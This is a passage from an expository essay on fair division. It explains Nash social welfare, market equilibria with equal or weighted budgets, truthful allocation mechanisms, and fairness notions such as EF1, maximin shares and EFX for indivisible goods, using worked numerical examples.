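| 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.4 | half of good 1 | (4.5, 7) |
| 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | five sixths of good 1 | (7.5, 5) |
| 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.25 | all of good 1 | (9, 4) |
| 0.95 | 0.9 and 0.1 | all of good 1 and half of good 2 | (9.5, 2) |

Raising Ana's weight from 0.6 to 0.9 does not benefit her, because all the extra money goes into a higher price for a good she already gets all of.

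### Equal incomes, envy and fair shares

The economist Hal Varian proposed the market with equal budgets, known as the competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI), as a standard of fairness in 1974. Instead of handing out money, one can also give everybody an equal share of each good and let them trade. Ana and Ben then start with half of each good and utilities of (5, 5). Ana sells her half of good 2 for 0.2 and spends the money on another third of good 1, which raises her utility to 7.5. Ben gives up a third of good 1 for half of good 2. Each is worth 2 to him, so his utility stays at 5. Ana gets all the gain from trade because the relative price of the goods equals the rate at which Ben is willing to swap them. Someone who thinks trading partners should split the gain would prefer the egalitarian (6, 6).

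What Varian's standard does guarantee is that nobody envies anybody. The argument, which Caragiannis and colleagues repeat, takes one line: with equal budgets every agent could have bought anyone else's bundle and chose her own. With unequal budgets, an agent with half of another's money could still have bought half of the other's bundle. So for any two agents *i* and *k*,

$$\frac{u_i(x_i)}{w_i} \ge \frac{u_i(x_k)}{w_k},$$

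where $u_i(x_k)$ is agent *i*'s value for agent *k*'s bundle. In the table's third row, Ben has 4 and values Ana's bundle at 6, so he envies her in the ordinary sense. Per unit of entitlement he is better off, with 4/0.25 = 16 against 6/0.75 = 8.

Prices also give an easy proof of proportionality, the guarantee that an agent with weight *w* gets at least the fraction *w* of her value for all the goods. The goods cost 1 in total, so with a budget of *w* she can buy the fraction *w* of every good, and the bundle she chooses is at least as good for her. Ben gets exactly this minimum, 5 out of 10, at equal budgets. Proportionality is much weaker than proportional fairness, despite the similar name.

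### Finding the prices

The program maximises a concave function over a convex set, so any local optimum is global and standard methods can approximate it to any desired accuracy. For additive utilities, there are also exact algorithms that work like an auction. Xu and colleagues describe one by Devanur, Papadimitriou, Saberi and Vazirani, which starts with prices so low that all goods sell and buyers have money left over, then raises the prices.

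For Ana and Ben, suppose the prices of goods 1 and 2 start at 0.15 and 0.10. Ana wants only good 1, and Ben is indifferent between the two. The algorithm raises both prices by the same factor, which keeps Ben indifferent. With equal budgets, the prices rise together until they reach 0.6 and 0.4, when all the money is spent. If Ana has 0.75 and Ben has 0.25, the prices rise together only until they reach 0.375 and 0.25. Ben is the only buyer interested in good 2, and it now costs his entire budget. The algorithm freezes that price and keeps raising the price of good 1 until it reaches 0.75, Ana's entire budget. With more agents, the hard part is finding groups of goods whose total price equals the combined budgets of the buyers interested in them. The algorithm finds them by computing how much money can flow from buyers to the goods they want most.

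James Orlin later found a method that takes on the order of $(n+m)^4\log(n+m)$ arithmetic steps for *n* agents and *m* goods, however many digits the values have.

All of this assumes that all the goods are available at the start, but a food bank has to give out each donation as it arrives. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies that case. It cites an earlier result that if the agents' values can be arbitrary, no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction of order $1/n$ of the best Nash welfare. The known bad cases need values that differ by enormous factors. If the agents' values for the whole supply differ by at most a factor $\lambda$, the paper's algorithm falls short of the best Nash welfare by a factor that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of $\lambda n$.

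### Lying about values

The program relies on reported values, and people can gain by misreporting them. Ben's true values are 6 and 4. If he reports 8.9 and 1.1 instead, the prices become 0.89 and 0.11, and Ana's money now buys only 56 per cent of good 1. She still spends everything on good 1, because it costs about eight times as much as good 2 and she values it nine times as much, so Ben still gets all of good 2. Measured by true values, Ana's utility falls from 7.5 to 5.06 and Ben's rises from 5 to 6.63. Ben gains because understating his value for good 2 lowers its price, even though he is its only buyer.

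Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, study how much welfare is lost when all agents report strategically. They analyse Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only her own report. With additive utilities, the weighted Nash welfare in any such equilibrium is at least half of the best possible, and in some cases it falls to about 69 per cent. Every agent still gets her proportional share. If agents need goods in fixed proportions, such as processor time and memory, the loss can reach a factor of *n*.

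They find that an older procedure, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's trading post, does better. Each agent divides her budget among the goods without reporting anything, and each good is split in proportion to the money spent on it. An agent can therefore influence a good's price only by spending money on it. In equilibrium, the trading post also achieves at least half of the maximum Nash welfare for additive and other concave utilities, and it can come as close as desired to the maximum when agents need goods in fixed proportions.

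The trading post still loses some Nash welfare. In its equilibrium for Ana and Ben with equal budgets, Ana puts 0.47 on good 1 and Ben puts 0.36, far more than the 0.1 he would spend in the market. Their utilities are about (5.3, 5.9), with a geometric mean 9 per cent below the best. An equilibrium may also fail to exist if only one person wants a particular good. She keeps cutting her bid for it, because any positive bid wins the whole good and a bid of zero loses it.

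### The Partial Allocation Mechanism

A procedure is truthful if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. No truthful procedure without payments always reaches the Nash optimum, even with two agents and two goods. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) gives a truthful procedure that gets within a constant factor of the optimum by discarding some of the goods.

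Their Partial Allocation Mechanism first computes the Nash optimum $x^*$ from the reports. Then, for each agent *i*, it computes the optimum $x^*_{-i}$ that the others would reach if she were absent. Agent *i* keeps the same fraction $f_i$ of everything the optimum gave her, where

$$f_i = \left(\frac{\prod_{k\ne i} u_k(x^*)^{w_k}}{\prod_{k\ne i} u_k(x^*_{-i})^{w_k}}\right)^{1/w_i}.$$

An agent loses more of her bundle the more her presence lowers the others' utilities. With equal budgets, Ben has a utility of 5 and would have 10 without Ana, so Ana keeps half of her bundle. Ana has a utility of 7.5 and would have 10 without Ben, so Ben keeps three quarters of his. Both end up with a utility of 3.75.

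Honesty is optimal because of how the reduction works. Agent *i*'s utility after the reduction is $f_i$ times her utility at $x^*$. Raised to the power $w_i$, this equals the weighted product of everyone's utilities divided by the denominator above. Her report does not affect that denominator, so she does best when the weighted product, calculated with her true utility, is as large as possible. The mechanism maximises that product if she tells the truth. If Ben lied, he would still get a bundle worth 6.63, but he would keep only 51 per cent of it, for a utility of 3.35.

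The guarantee follows from proportional fairness. When agent *i* disappears from an equal-weight problem, she loses 100 per cent, so the percentage gains of the other $n-1$ agents add up to at most 100. The product of their gains is largest if the gains are equal, which gives

$$f_i \ge \Big(1+\frac{1}{n-1}\Big)^{-(n-1)} > \frac1e \approx 0.368.$$

The bound is 1/2 for two agents and 4/9 for three. With unequal weights, $n-1$ becomes the ratio of the others' total weight to agent *i*'s own. An agent with weight 0.8 therefore keeps at least 67 per cent, and one with weight 0.2 keeps at least 41 per cent. The worst case is a single good that everyone wants. With equal weights and additive utilities, the final allocation is also envy-free.

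In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, each participant pays money equal to the loss that her presence causes the others. Cole and colleagues show that the withheld fractions are exactly these payments if everyone's gains are measured by the logarithm of utility.

The waste is worthwhile only in some cases. Cutting both goods in half is also truthful, since it ignores the reports, and it would give Ana and Ben 5 each instead of 3.75. For two agents, an equal split guarantees half of the Nash utility, as the mechanism does, and wastes nothing. The mechanism does better when many agents want different things. If a hundred people each want a different good, the mechanism lets them all keep their whole good, while an equal split would leave each with a hundredth of it.

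Withholding a fraction of every bundle also has a practical drawback. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) points out that a market equilibrium always exists in which agents need to share at most $n-1$ goods, whereas withholding in effect makes them share every good with somebody, perhaps the government.

No truthful procedure can do much better. Suppose each of *n* agents has her own favourite good, which she values at 1, the same as all the ordinary goods together. At the Nash optimum, everybody gets her favourite and an equal part of the ordinary goods, for a utility of $1+1/n$. If one agent claimed to like all goods equally, the Nash optimum would give her nearly all the ordinary goods, because the others would be content with their favourites. She would also keep her own favourite, which nobody else wants much, so her true utility would be nearly 2. A truthful procedure that guarantees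 everyone a fraction $\rho$ of her Nash utility must therefore give each honest agent about $2\rho$, or she would lie. It cannot give all of them more than $1+1/n$, so $\rho$ is at most $(n+1)/2n$, which is three quarters for two agents and approaches one half as *n* grows.

In special cases, truthful procedures can guarantee agents a larger fraction of their Nash utility. With only two goods, *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (2012) describes one that gives all agents the same fraction, at least $n/(n+1)$. Cole and colleagues designed their second mechanism for problems with many more agents than goods, such as the Czech privatisation of the early 1990s, when citizens bid with vouchers for shares in 1,491 firms and over 90 per cent of those eligible took part. It gives each agent a share of only one good. If every good's market price is at least the combined budgets of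 *k* agents, everyone gets at least $k/(k+1)$ of her Nash utility, or 99 per cent when *k* is 100.

### Where the equivalence fails

The derivation of the budgets used additive utilities at one step, to show that the agent's marginal values, multiplied by the quantities she holds, add up to her utility. This also holds for any utility that is homogeneous of degree one, meaning that doubling the bundle doubles the utility. In 1961, Eisenberg extended the theorem to concave utilities of this kind, which include utilities for goods needed in fixed proportions.

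The market outcome and the Nash welfare optimum can differ when utility has diminishing returns to scale. Suppose two households with equal budgets share a tank of water. The first values every litre equally, so its utility is its share *x*. The second needs a tenth of the tank for drinking and values that water ten times as much per litre as the rest, so its utility from a share *x* is $10x$ up to a tenth and $1+(x-0.1)$ beyond. The market gives each household half the tank, for utilities of 0.5 and 1.4 and a product of 0.7. Nash welfare is highest when the second household gets only its drinking water, for utilities of 0.9 and 1 and a product of 0.9.

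The multiplier on water is then 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and at that price the second household spends 0.06 of its budget of 0.5. The rest of its money buys nothing. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*, explain the gap by a difference in how agents choose. At a market equilibrium an agent gets the most utility her budget can buy, while at the Nash optimum she gets the bundle that maximises

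$$w_i \ln u_i(x_i) - \text{the cost of } x_i,$$

so that the budget is no longer a sum she may as well use up. For homogeneous utilities the two choices coincide. For other concave utilities the second never costs more than the budget, but it may cost less.

The second household also values its neighbour's share at 1.8 and its own at 1, so the Nash optimum is no longer envy-free. Garg and colleagues prove that, for any concave utilities, each agent still gets at least half the value her budget could buy at the Nash prices and, with equal budgets, at least half of her value for anyone else's bundle. Conversely, every market equilibrium reaches at least 69 per cent of the highest Nash welfare. Both bounds are tight.

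For such utilities there may be several equilibria, and they can treat the same person very differently. Suppose ten agents with equal budgets share ten goods. Each of the first nine agents wants a different one of the first nine goods, of which there is enough to satisfy her need for it completely, and cares slightly about the tenth good. The last agent wants only the tenth. If all goods cost the same, the last agent gets the whole of the tenth good. If the first nine goods are free, everyone spends their whole budget on the tenth good and she gets a tenth of it. The Nash optimum is the first of these equilibria. For a broad class of utilities, including every sum of concave functions of the individual goods, Garg and colleagues show that the Nash optimum gives each agent at least half the utility of her best equilibrium.

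Computing a market equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for simple utilities of this kind, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely. Maximising Nash welfare is still a convex program, and its optimum is a reasonable substitute for the market's outcome here if being off by a factor of two is acceptable.

*Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* (2016) shows that a modified program still finds the equilibrium when buyers value the money they keep. If the goods are indivisible, however, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, when two agents with equal budgets want the same painting, both demand it at any price up to their budget, and neither can afford it at a higher price.

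## Indivisible goods: how close the rule comes to envy-freeness

When two agents want the same painting, no price clears the market, and no allocation is envy-free because whoever goes without the painting prefers the other's bundle. Some problems with indivisible goods have envy-free allocations, but determining whether one exists is computationally hard.

One repair is to solve the problem as if the goods were divisible, which gives an envy-free market outcome, and then assign each shared good to one of the agents sharing it. Caragiannis and colleagues started from this idea, hoping that rounding would create only a little envy, but they found a counterexample with one good of type a and ten goods each of types b, c and d.

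| Value of each good | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Agent 2 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the goods are divisible, the product is highest when agent 1 gets all the b goods, agent 2 all the c goods and agent 3 all the d goods, and the three share good a. Rounding can therefore decide only who gets a. If agent 1 gets it, agent 2 has goods worth 10 to her and values agent 3's bundle at 13, or 11.7 with one good removed. If agent 2 or agent 3 gets it, agent 1 has goods worth 10 to her and values the bundle of the one who did not get a at 13, or 11.7 with one good removed. Maximising the product directly over whole goods instead gives agent 2 good a and a single c, and gives agent 1 the other nine c goods, although the divisible solution gave agent 1 none of them.

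### Envy up to one good

Write $A_i$ for agent *i*'s bundle and $v_i(A_j)$ for her value for agent *j*'s. An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if, for any two agents *i* and *j* where *j* has at least one good, some good *g* in $A_j$ satisfies

$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}),$$

where the right side is her value for *j*'s bundle without *g*. With indivisible goods, Ben gets 4 and values Ana's bundle at 6, but that bundle is a single good, so the allocation is EF1.

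EF1 is easy to achieve on its own. It holds if agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good. Each good an agent picks is worth at least as much to her as any good another agent picks before her next turn. Each other agent picks at most one good before her first turn, so removing that good from their bundle eliminates any envy she has of them. But taking turns gives everyone almost the same number of goods, so two agents may both gain by trading one good for several afterwards.

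Envy-freeness up to one good is much harder to guarantee together with Pareto optimality than alone. Suppose agent 1 values three goods at 5, 5 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 4, 4 and 2. The sum of utilities is highest when agent 1 gets the first two goods and agent 2 gets the third, which gives them utilities of 10 and 2. This allocation is Pareto optimal, but agent 2 values each of agent 1's goods at 4, so she would still envy agent 1 if either one were removed.

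Maximising the minimum utility does not guarantee EF1 either. Suppose agent 1 wants only good 1, agent 2 values four goods at 20, 0, 5 and 5, and agent 3 values them at 0, 6, 12 and 12. Agent 1 must get good 1, or the minimum is zero. The minimum is then highest, at 6, when agent 3 gets good 2 and agent 2 gets goods 3 and 4. Agent 3 values each of agent 2's goods at 12, so she still envies agent 2 after either one is removed. Choosing the EF1 allocation with the largest sum of utilities does not guarantee Pareto optimality. By computer search, Caragiannis and colleagues found a case with four agents and ten goods where two agents would both gain from a swap, but the swap would violate EF1 by making a third agent too envious.

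### Why the highest product is EF1

Caragiannis and colleagues (2016; journal version 2019) proved that with additive utilities and equal weights, every MNW allocation is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. When all utilities are positive, Pareto optimality follows directly because any change that benefits someone and hurts nobody raises the product of utilities.

To prove EF1, suppose for contradiction that an allocation maximizes the product, which is positive, but agent *i* envies agent *j* whichever good we remove from *j*'s bundle. Among the goods in $A_j$ that *i* values at all, let $g^*$ be the one with the lowest ratio $v_j(g)/v_i(g)$, so *j* loses the least value for each unit *i* gains. We show that moving $g^*$ to *i* raises the product.

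The lowest ratio in a bundle cannot exceed the ratio of the totals, so

$$\frac{v_j(g^*)}{v_i(g^*)} \le \frac{v_j(A_j)}{v_i(A_j)}.$$

Because *i* still envies *j* after we remove $g^*$,

$$v_i(A_i) + v_i(g^*) < v_i(A_j).$$

Combining the two inequalities gives

$$v_j(g^*)\,\big(v_i(A_i)+v_i(g^*)\big) < v_i(g^*)\,v_j(A_j).$$

Adding $v_i(A_i)\,v_j(A_j)$ to both sides and rearranging turns this into

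$$\big(v_i(A_i)+v_i(g^*)\big)\big(v_j(A_j)-v_j(g^*)\big) > v_i(A_i)\,v_j(A_j).$$

The left side is the product of the two utilities after the move. Nobody else's utility changes, so the whole product increases, which contradicts the assumption that it was already maximal.

In the example with three goods, the first two have the same ratio, 5/4. Moving either from agent 1 to agent 2 changes the utilities from (10, 2) to (5, 6) and raises the product from 20 to 30. In general, the choice of good matters, since moving one that *j* values highly and *i* values little can lower the product.

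The proof compares an allocation only with those that differ from it by one transfer. An allocation with positive utilities is therefore EF1 if no single transfer can raise the product of utilities, even if that product is not the highest possible. Such an allocation may not be Pareto optimal. An allocation whose product is only close to the maximum is not guaranteed to be EF1, which matters because finding the exact maximum is computationally hard.

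The MNW allocation is sometimes proportionally fair, as it always is with divisible goods, and then there is no envy. Proportional fairness implies that moving any one good from *j* to *i* gives *i* a percentage gain no larger than *j*'s percentage loss. The losses from moving all of *j*'s goods add up to 100 per cent, so *i* values *j*'s whole bundle no more than *i*'s own.

The theorem also covers mixtures of divisible and indivisible goods, such as an inheritance of furniture and money. Removing one indivisible good from the envied bundle is then enough to end the envy. Spliddit's program cuts each divisible good into a hundred equal parts and treats each part as a good, so removing either one indivisible good or 1 per cent of a divisible one ends the envy.

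### When every product is zero

When three agents share two paintings, the MNW rule picks a largest set *S* of agents who can all have positive utility at once, so the paintings go to two different agents. EF1 depends on this step because if one agent got both paintings, the others would still envy her after we removed one. The theorem holds whichever largest set the rule picks.

Inside *S* the product is positive, so the proof above applies. Agents outside *S* get nothing, so nobody envies them. The remaining case is an agent *i* outside *S* who envies an agent *j* in *S* whichever good we remove from *j*'s bundle. Agent *j* has at least one good that *j* values, and *i* must still want something else in the bundle when we remove that good. Moving this other good to *i* would give *i* positive utility and leave *j* with positive utility too, which contradicts the choice of *S* as a largest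 set.

The allocation is also Pareto optimal. A change that hurts nobody keeps the utility of everyone in *S* positive. It cannot give anyone else positive utility, because *S* is already as large as possible, and it cannot raise any utility within *S*, because the product of those utilities is at its maximum.

### Maximin shares

EF1 and Pareto optimality together allow some poor outcomes. Suppose agent 1 values two goods equally and agent 2 wants only the second. Giving both goods to agent 1 satisfies both conditions, but almost everyone would give the first good to agent 1 and the second to agent 2, as the MNW rule does.

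The economist Eric Budish introduced another standard, the maximin share, in 2011. It extends the method in which one person cuts and the other chooses. An agent's maximin share is the most she could be sure of getting if she divided the goods into *n* bundles and everyone else chose before her. In rare cases no allocation gives everyone their full maximin share, but algorithms designed for the purpose guarantee everyone at least two thirds of it.

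EF1 and Pareto optimality together guarantee each of $n$ agents only $1/n$ of her maximin share. Suppose three agents all value two goods at 3 each and three others at 1 each. Everyone's maximin share is 3. An allocation with utilities (4, 4, 1) satisfies EF1 and Pareto optimality, yet it gives the last agent only a third of her share. The MNW rule picks (3, 3, 3) because the product of utilities is 27, compared with 16 for (4, 4, 1).

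Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the MNW rule always gives each agent at least the fraction

$$\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{4n-3}}$$

of her maximin share.

| Agents | Guaranteed fraction of the maximin share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.333 |
| 13 | 0.25 |

To see where the formula comes from, let *u* be agent *i*'s utility, and suppose her maximin share is $\beta u$, with $\beta$ above 1. In agent *j*'s bundle, let *i*'s favourite good be worth $xu$ to her and the rest of the bundle $ru$. Let *f* be the fraction of *j*'s own utility that comes from that favourite good. Moving the good to *i* cannot raise the product, and neither can moving everything else in the bundle, so

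$$(1+x)(1-f) \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad (1+r)f \le 1.$$

The first inequality gives $f \ge x/(1+x)$, and substituting this into the second gives $r \le 1/x$. The more *i* values the best good in *j*'s bundle, the less the rest of that bundle can be worth to her. EF1 also gives $r \le 1$.

If no good is worth more to *i* than her maximin share, then *x* is at most $\beta$, and *j*'s whole bundle is worth at most $(\beta + 1/\beta)u$ to her. When she divides all the goods into *n* bundles, the worst bundle is worth at most an *n*-th of the total, so

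$$n\beta \le 1 + (n-1)\Big(\beta + \frac1\beta\Big), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad \beta^2 \le \beta + n - 1.$$

Solving for $1/\beta$ gives the formula. If some goods are worth more than her maximin share, we can put each of them in its own bundle, and counting the other bundles leads to the same inequality.

The bound is tight for every *n*, even though the proof seems loose because it treats most of the goods as divisible. This example with three agents nearly reaches the bound.

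| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 21 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The MNW rule gives agent 1 only good 1, for utilities of (21, 30, 30) and a product of 18,900. Moving good 2 to her would lower the product to 61 × 10 × 30 = 18,300, and moving good 3 would lower it to 31 × 20 × 30 = 18,600. But she could divide the goods into bundles worth 41, 40 and 40 to her, so her maximin share is 40 and she gets 52.5 per cent of it. Lowering her value for good 1 from 21 towards 20 brings this fraction as close to one half as we like.

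For any two agents, the MNW rule divides their combined goods exactly as it would if they were the only agents, so the two-agent bound of 0.618 applies to every pair. Each agent gets at least 0.618 of what Caragiannis and colleagues call her pairwise maximin share, the most she could secure by splitting her own and another agent's goods into two bundles and taking the worse one.

### The evidence from Spliddit

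Spliddit used a different method before May 2016. It looked first for an envy-free allocation. If none existed, it looked for one that gave each of the *n* users at least $1/n$ of her value for all the goods, and failing that, for one that gave each user at least her maximin share. Among the allocations that met the highest feasible standard, it picked the one with the largest sum of the users' values.

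The user who wrote about four brothers and their furniture had also tried the demonstration with three people and five goods, each worth 200 points to everyone. The website gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others, and he asked why. No division meets the first two standards in this case. Any division of five goods into three bundles leaves some bundle with at most one good, so each person's maximin share is only 200 points. Every complete allocation totals 1,000 points, so the sum is the same for 3–1–1 and 2–2–1. The product is higher for 2–2–1, since 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1, and the 3–1–1 division is not even EF1.

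Caragiannis and colleagues later ran the MNW rule on all 1,281 problems that users had created by then, with 2 to 10 people and 3 to 93 goods. It gave everyone a full maximin share in more than 95 per cent of the problems and a full pairwise share in more than 90 per cent, and nobody got less than three quarters of either.

These results are far better than the worst cases, but more than 95 per cent of the problems on the site involved at most three people, so the results are weak evidence about large groups. They also don't show that the rule beats the older method on maximin shares, which the older method aimed at directly. In practice, researchers have always found full maximin allocations. The better argument for the change is the case of the five equal goods, where the older method met its own standard but produced a division that looked wrong to the person using it.

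### Goods that lose value together

Utilities are called submodular when a good never adds more value to a bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. This allows for diminishing returns, as when a second refrigerator is worth less than the first. The MNW rule can violate EF1 under such utilities. For example, suppose each of two agents can use only two goods, so that a bundle is worth the sum of its best two.

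| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

The product is highest, at 4, when agent 1 gets goods 1 and 2 and agent 2 gets the others. Each agent then has a utility of 2. But agent 2 values either of agent 1's goods at 2.5, so she envies agent 1 even after we remove one of them.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that with submodular utilities every MNW allocation is Pareto optimal and satisfies marginal EF1, a weaker property than EF1. An allocation is marginally EF1 if, for any two agents, some good can be removed from the second agent's bundle so that adding the rest to the first agent's bundle would raise her utility by no more than its current level. In the example, adding good 1 to agent 2's bundle would raise her utility by 1.5, from 2 to 3.5, so she meets the condition. Under marginal EF1, an agent always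 has at least half of her value for anyone else's bundle less one good, because that bundle together with her own is worth at most twice what she has.

Earlier work left open whether a rule other than the Nash rule could achieve full EF1 and Pareto optimality for submodular utilities. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *When One Good Is Not Enough*, showed that none can. In their example, two agents share eight goods of two types, and any four goods are worth nearly as much as all eight. EF1 holds only when each agent gets four goods, but for every such split there is an uneven one that both agents prefer. Each agent's loss in this example is at most about 4 per cent.

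Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations*, found that the conflict remains even if every extra good adds to a bundle's value. Two agents can then always have both properties with up to seven goods, but not always with eight. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026) measures how much fairness two agents must give up. There is always a Pareto optimal allocation that gives each agent at least two thirds of her value for the other's bundle with one good removed, and no guarantee above three quarters is possible.

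Caragiannis and colleagues showed that if goods are worth more together than apart, EF1 and Pareto optimality can conflict even with two agents and four goods.

### Removing the least valuable good

EF1 allows us to remove the most valuable good from the envied bundle, even if it makes up most of the bundle's value. If one heir gets a house and a teaspoon and the other gets a teaspoon, the allocation is EF1, because without the house the bundles are equal. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore proposed envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), which requires the envy to disappear whichever good we remove, even the least valuable one. Their version ignores goods that the envious agent does not want at all, so it is slightly weaker than the version most later work uses. In Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026), Caragiannis calls EFX the property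 "closest to fairness" that researchers have for indivisible goods.

It is still unknown whether an EFX allocation always exists for four or more agents with additive utilities, an open problem listed in Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations*. One always exists for three agents, and *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (2026) adds several special cases, such as four agents with at most nine goods, or any number of agents with at most three different valuations among them. For additive utilities in general, the best guarantee so far, from *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026), is that each agent gets at least 64.77 per cent of her value for anyone else's bundle after any one good is removed from it.

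When utilities are not additive, an EFX allocation does not always exist. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, constructed a counterexample with three agents, eight goods and submodular utilities. They found the first version by writing the question as a logic formula and running a solver on it, then worked out a symmetrical example that people can check by hand. With three agents and at most seven goods, an EFX allocation always exists, even if utilities are not submodular. For chores, which everyone wants to avoid, an EFX allocation may not exist even with additive costs and four agents. Epoch AI treats that as some evidence that a counterexample may also exist for goods with additive utilities.

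The MNW rule guarantees EFX only in special cases. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* that it always reaches EFX when the agents' values for single goods take at most two different numbers, such as 1 and 3. With three numbers the guarantee can fail, even if they are close together. Suppose agent 1 values three goods at 9, 10 and 11, and agent 2 values them at 10, 9 and 11. The rule gives one agent a good worth 10 to her and the other agent the remaining two, for the highest possible product of 210. The first agent values those two goods at 9 and 11, so even after the 9 is removed, she prefers the other agent's bundle to her own. Giving one agent the good worth 11 and the other agent the remaining two, worth 19 to her, is EFX, but the product is only 209.

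The shortfall from EFX can look very large. Suppose agent 1 values three goods at 100, 0 and 0.5, and agent 2 values them at 100, 1 and 0.001. The MNW rule gives goods 1 and 3 to agent 1 and good 2 to agent 2. Even after good 3 is removed from agent 1's bundle, agent 2 values what remains at 100 and her own bundle at 1. Yet moving good 3 to agent 2 makes the allocation EFX and raises her utility only to 1.001. Amanatidis and colleagues therefore suggest comparing an agent's utility with what she would have after receiving just enough of the other agent's goods to satisfy EFX. The MNW rule always gives her at least half of that utility. Their example also casts some doubt on EFX itself, since whether a very unequal division satisfies it can depend on who holds a nearly worthless good.

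No other Pareto optimal rule guarantees EFX either. Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, give a counterexample with four agents and eight goods, where every agent values every good positively.

| | x | y | a | b | c | d | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
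| Agent 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Under EFX, whoever gets x or y can get nothing else. If an agent held x and a small good, everyone else would need a bundle at least as valuable as x alone, and the remaining goods are not worth enough for that. Giving x to agent 1, y to agent 2, c, d and p to agent 3, and a, b and q to agent 4 satisfies EFX, with utilities of (7, 7, 8, 6). But if agent 2 gets b, c and q, agent 3 gets y and p, and agent 4 gets a and d, the utilities become (7, 8, 8, 6). Agent 2 gains and no one loses, but this allocation violates EFX because agent 4 now prefers y alone to her whole bundle. Every EFX allocation in this example has such an improvement, which a computer can verify by checking all 65,536 allocations. Mahabadi and colleagues also show that Pareto optimality can rule out every approximation of EFX better than two thirds.

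Leaving some goods unallocated partly avoids the conflict. According to Akrami and colleagues, earlier work showed that, for additive utilities, there is always an incomplete allocation that satisfies EFX and has a geometric mean of utilities at least half the highest possible. Heirs dividing furniture, however, might not accept discarding some of it to avoid envy.

### Gaining from false reports

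An agent can gain by misreporting values for indivisible goods, just as for divisible ones. Ana values the two goods at 9 and 1, and Ben values them at 6 and 4. If Ben reports truthfully, he gets good 2. If he reports 9.5 and 0.5 instead, the product of reported utilities is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 when he gets good 2 and 1 × 9.5 = 9.5 when he gets good 1. The rule then gives him good 1, which raises his true utility from 4 to 6 and lowers Ana's from 9 to 1.

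A different Pareto optimal rule would not solve the problem. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that the only Pareto optimal rule that never rewards lying is serial dictatorship, in which one agent takes everything she wants, the next chooses from what remains, and so on. This is true even if agents can choose among only three values for each good.

When every value is 0 or 1, the conflict disappears. Halpern and colleagues prove that the MNW rule is then group strategyproof, meaning that no group of agents can misreport to the benefit of all its members, and that an algorithm can find the allocation quickly. For this result, the rule must break ties between allocations with the same product by a fixed order of agents, and leave goods that nobody wants unallocated.

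A lottery over such allocations can also prevent envy before the draw. If two agents both want a single good, neither envies the other before a coin toss decides who gets it, and either result is EF1. Halpern and colleagues show that with 0/1 values, a suitable lottery over MNW allocations always has both properties, and that agents still cannot gain by lying about their values. However, agents can report only whether they want a good, so a piano and a teaspoon count the same for anyone who wants both.

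Caragiannis and colleagues do not consider manipulation a serious problem on Spliddit, because users submit their values privately and most probably don't know in detail how the algorithm works. That seems reasonable for strangers, but brothers dividing their parents' furniture are likely to know which pieces the others want.

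## Whether any other welfare function is as fair

Maximising the sum or the minimum of the utilities can break EF1, but maximising the product never does. Many other functions remain, including power means with *p* very close to zero, and some of them might be expected to guarantee EF1 too.

Maximising a power mean other than Nash welfare can break EF1, even in a small case. Suppose two agents share four identical goods, worth 1 each to agent 1 and 200 each to agent 2. Only a two–two split is EF1, because an agent with one good envies an agent with three even after one of the three is removed. The product of the agents' values is highest at two–two, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. But at $p = -1$ the power mean is higher when agent 1 gets three goods, and at $p = 0.1$ it is higher when agent 2 does. With two hundred goods, a 10 per cent difference between the agents' values per good is enough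 to break EF1 at $p = 0.1$.

### From additive rules to all welfarist rules

A welfarist rule picks the allocation that maximises some function of the agents' utilities. It is additive if that function is a sum $\sum_i f(u_i)$ with the same increasing *f* for everyone. Choosing $f(u) = \log u$ gives MNW, and $f(u) = u$ gives the utilitarian sum. Suksompong (2022) proved in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* that MNW is the only additive welfarist rule that guarantees EF1.

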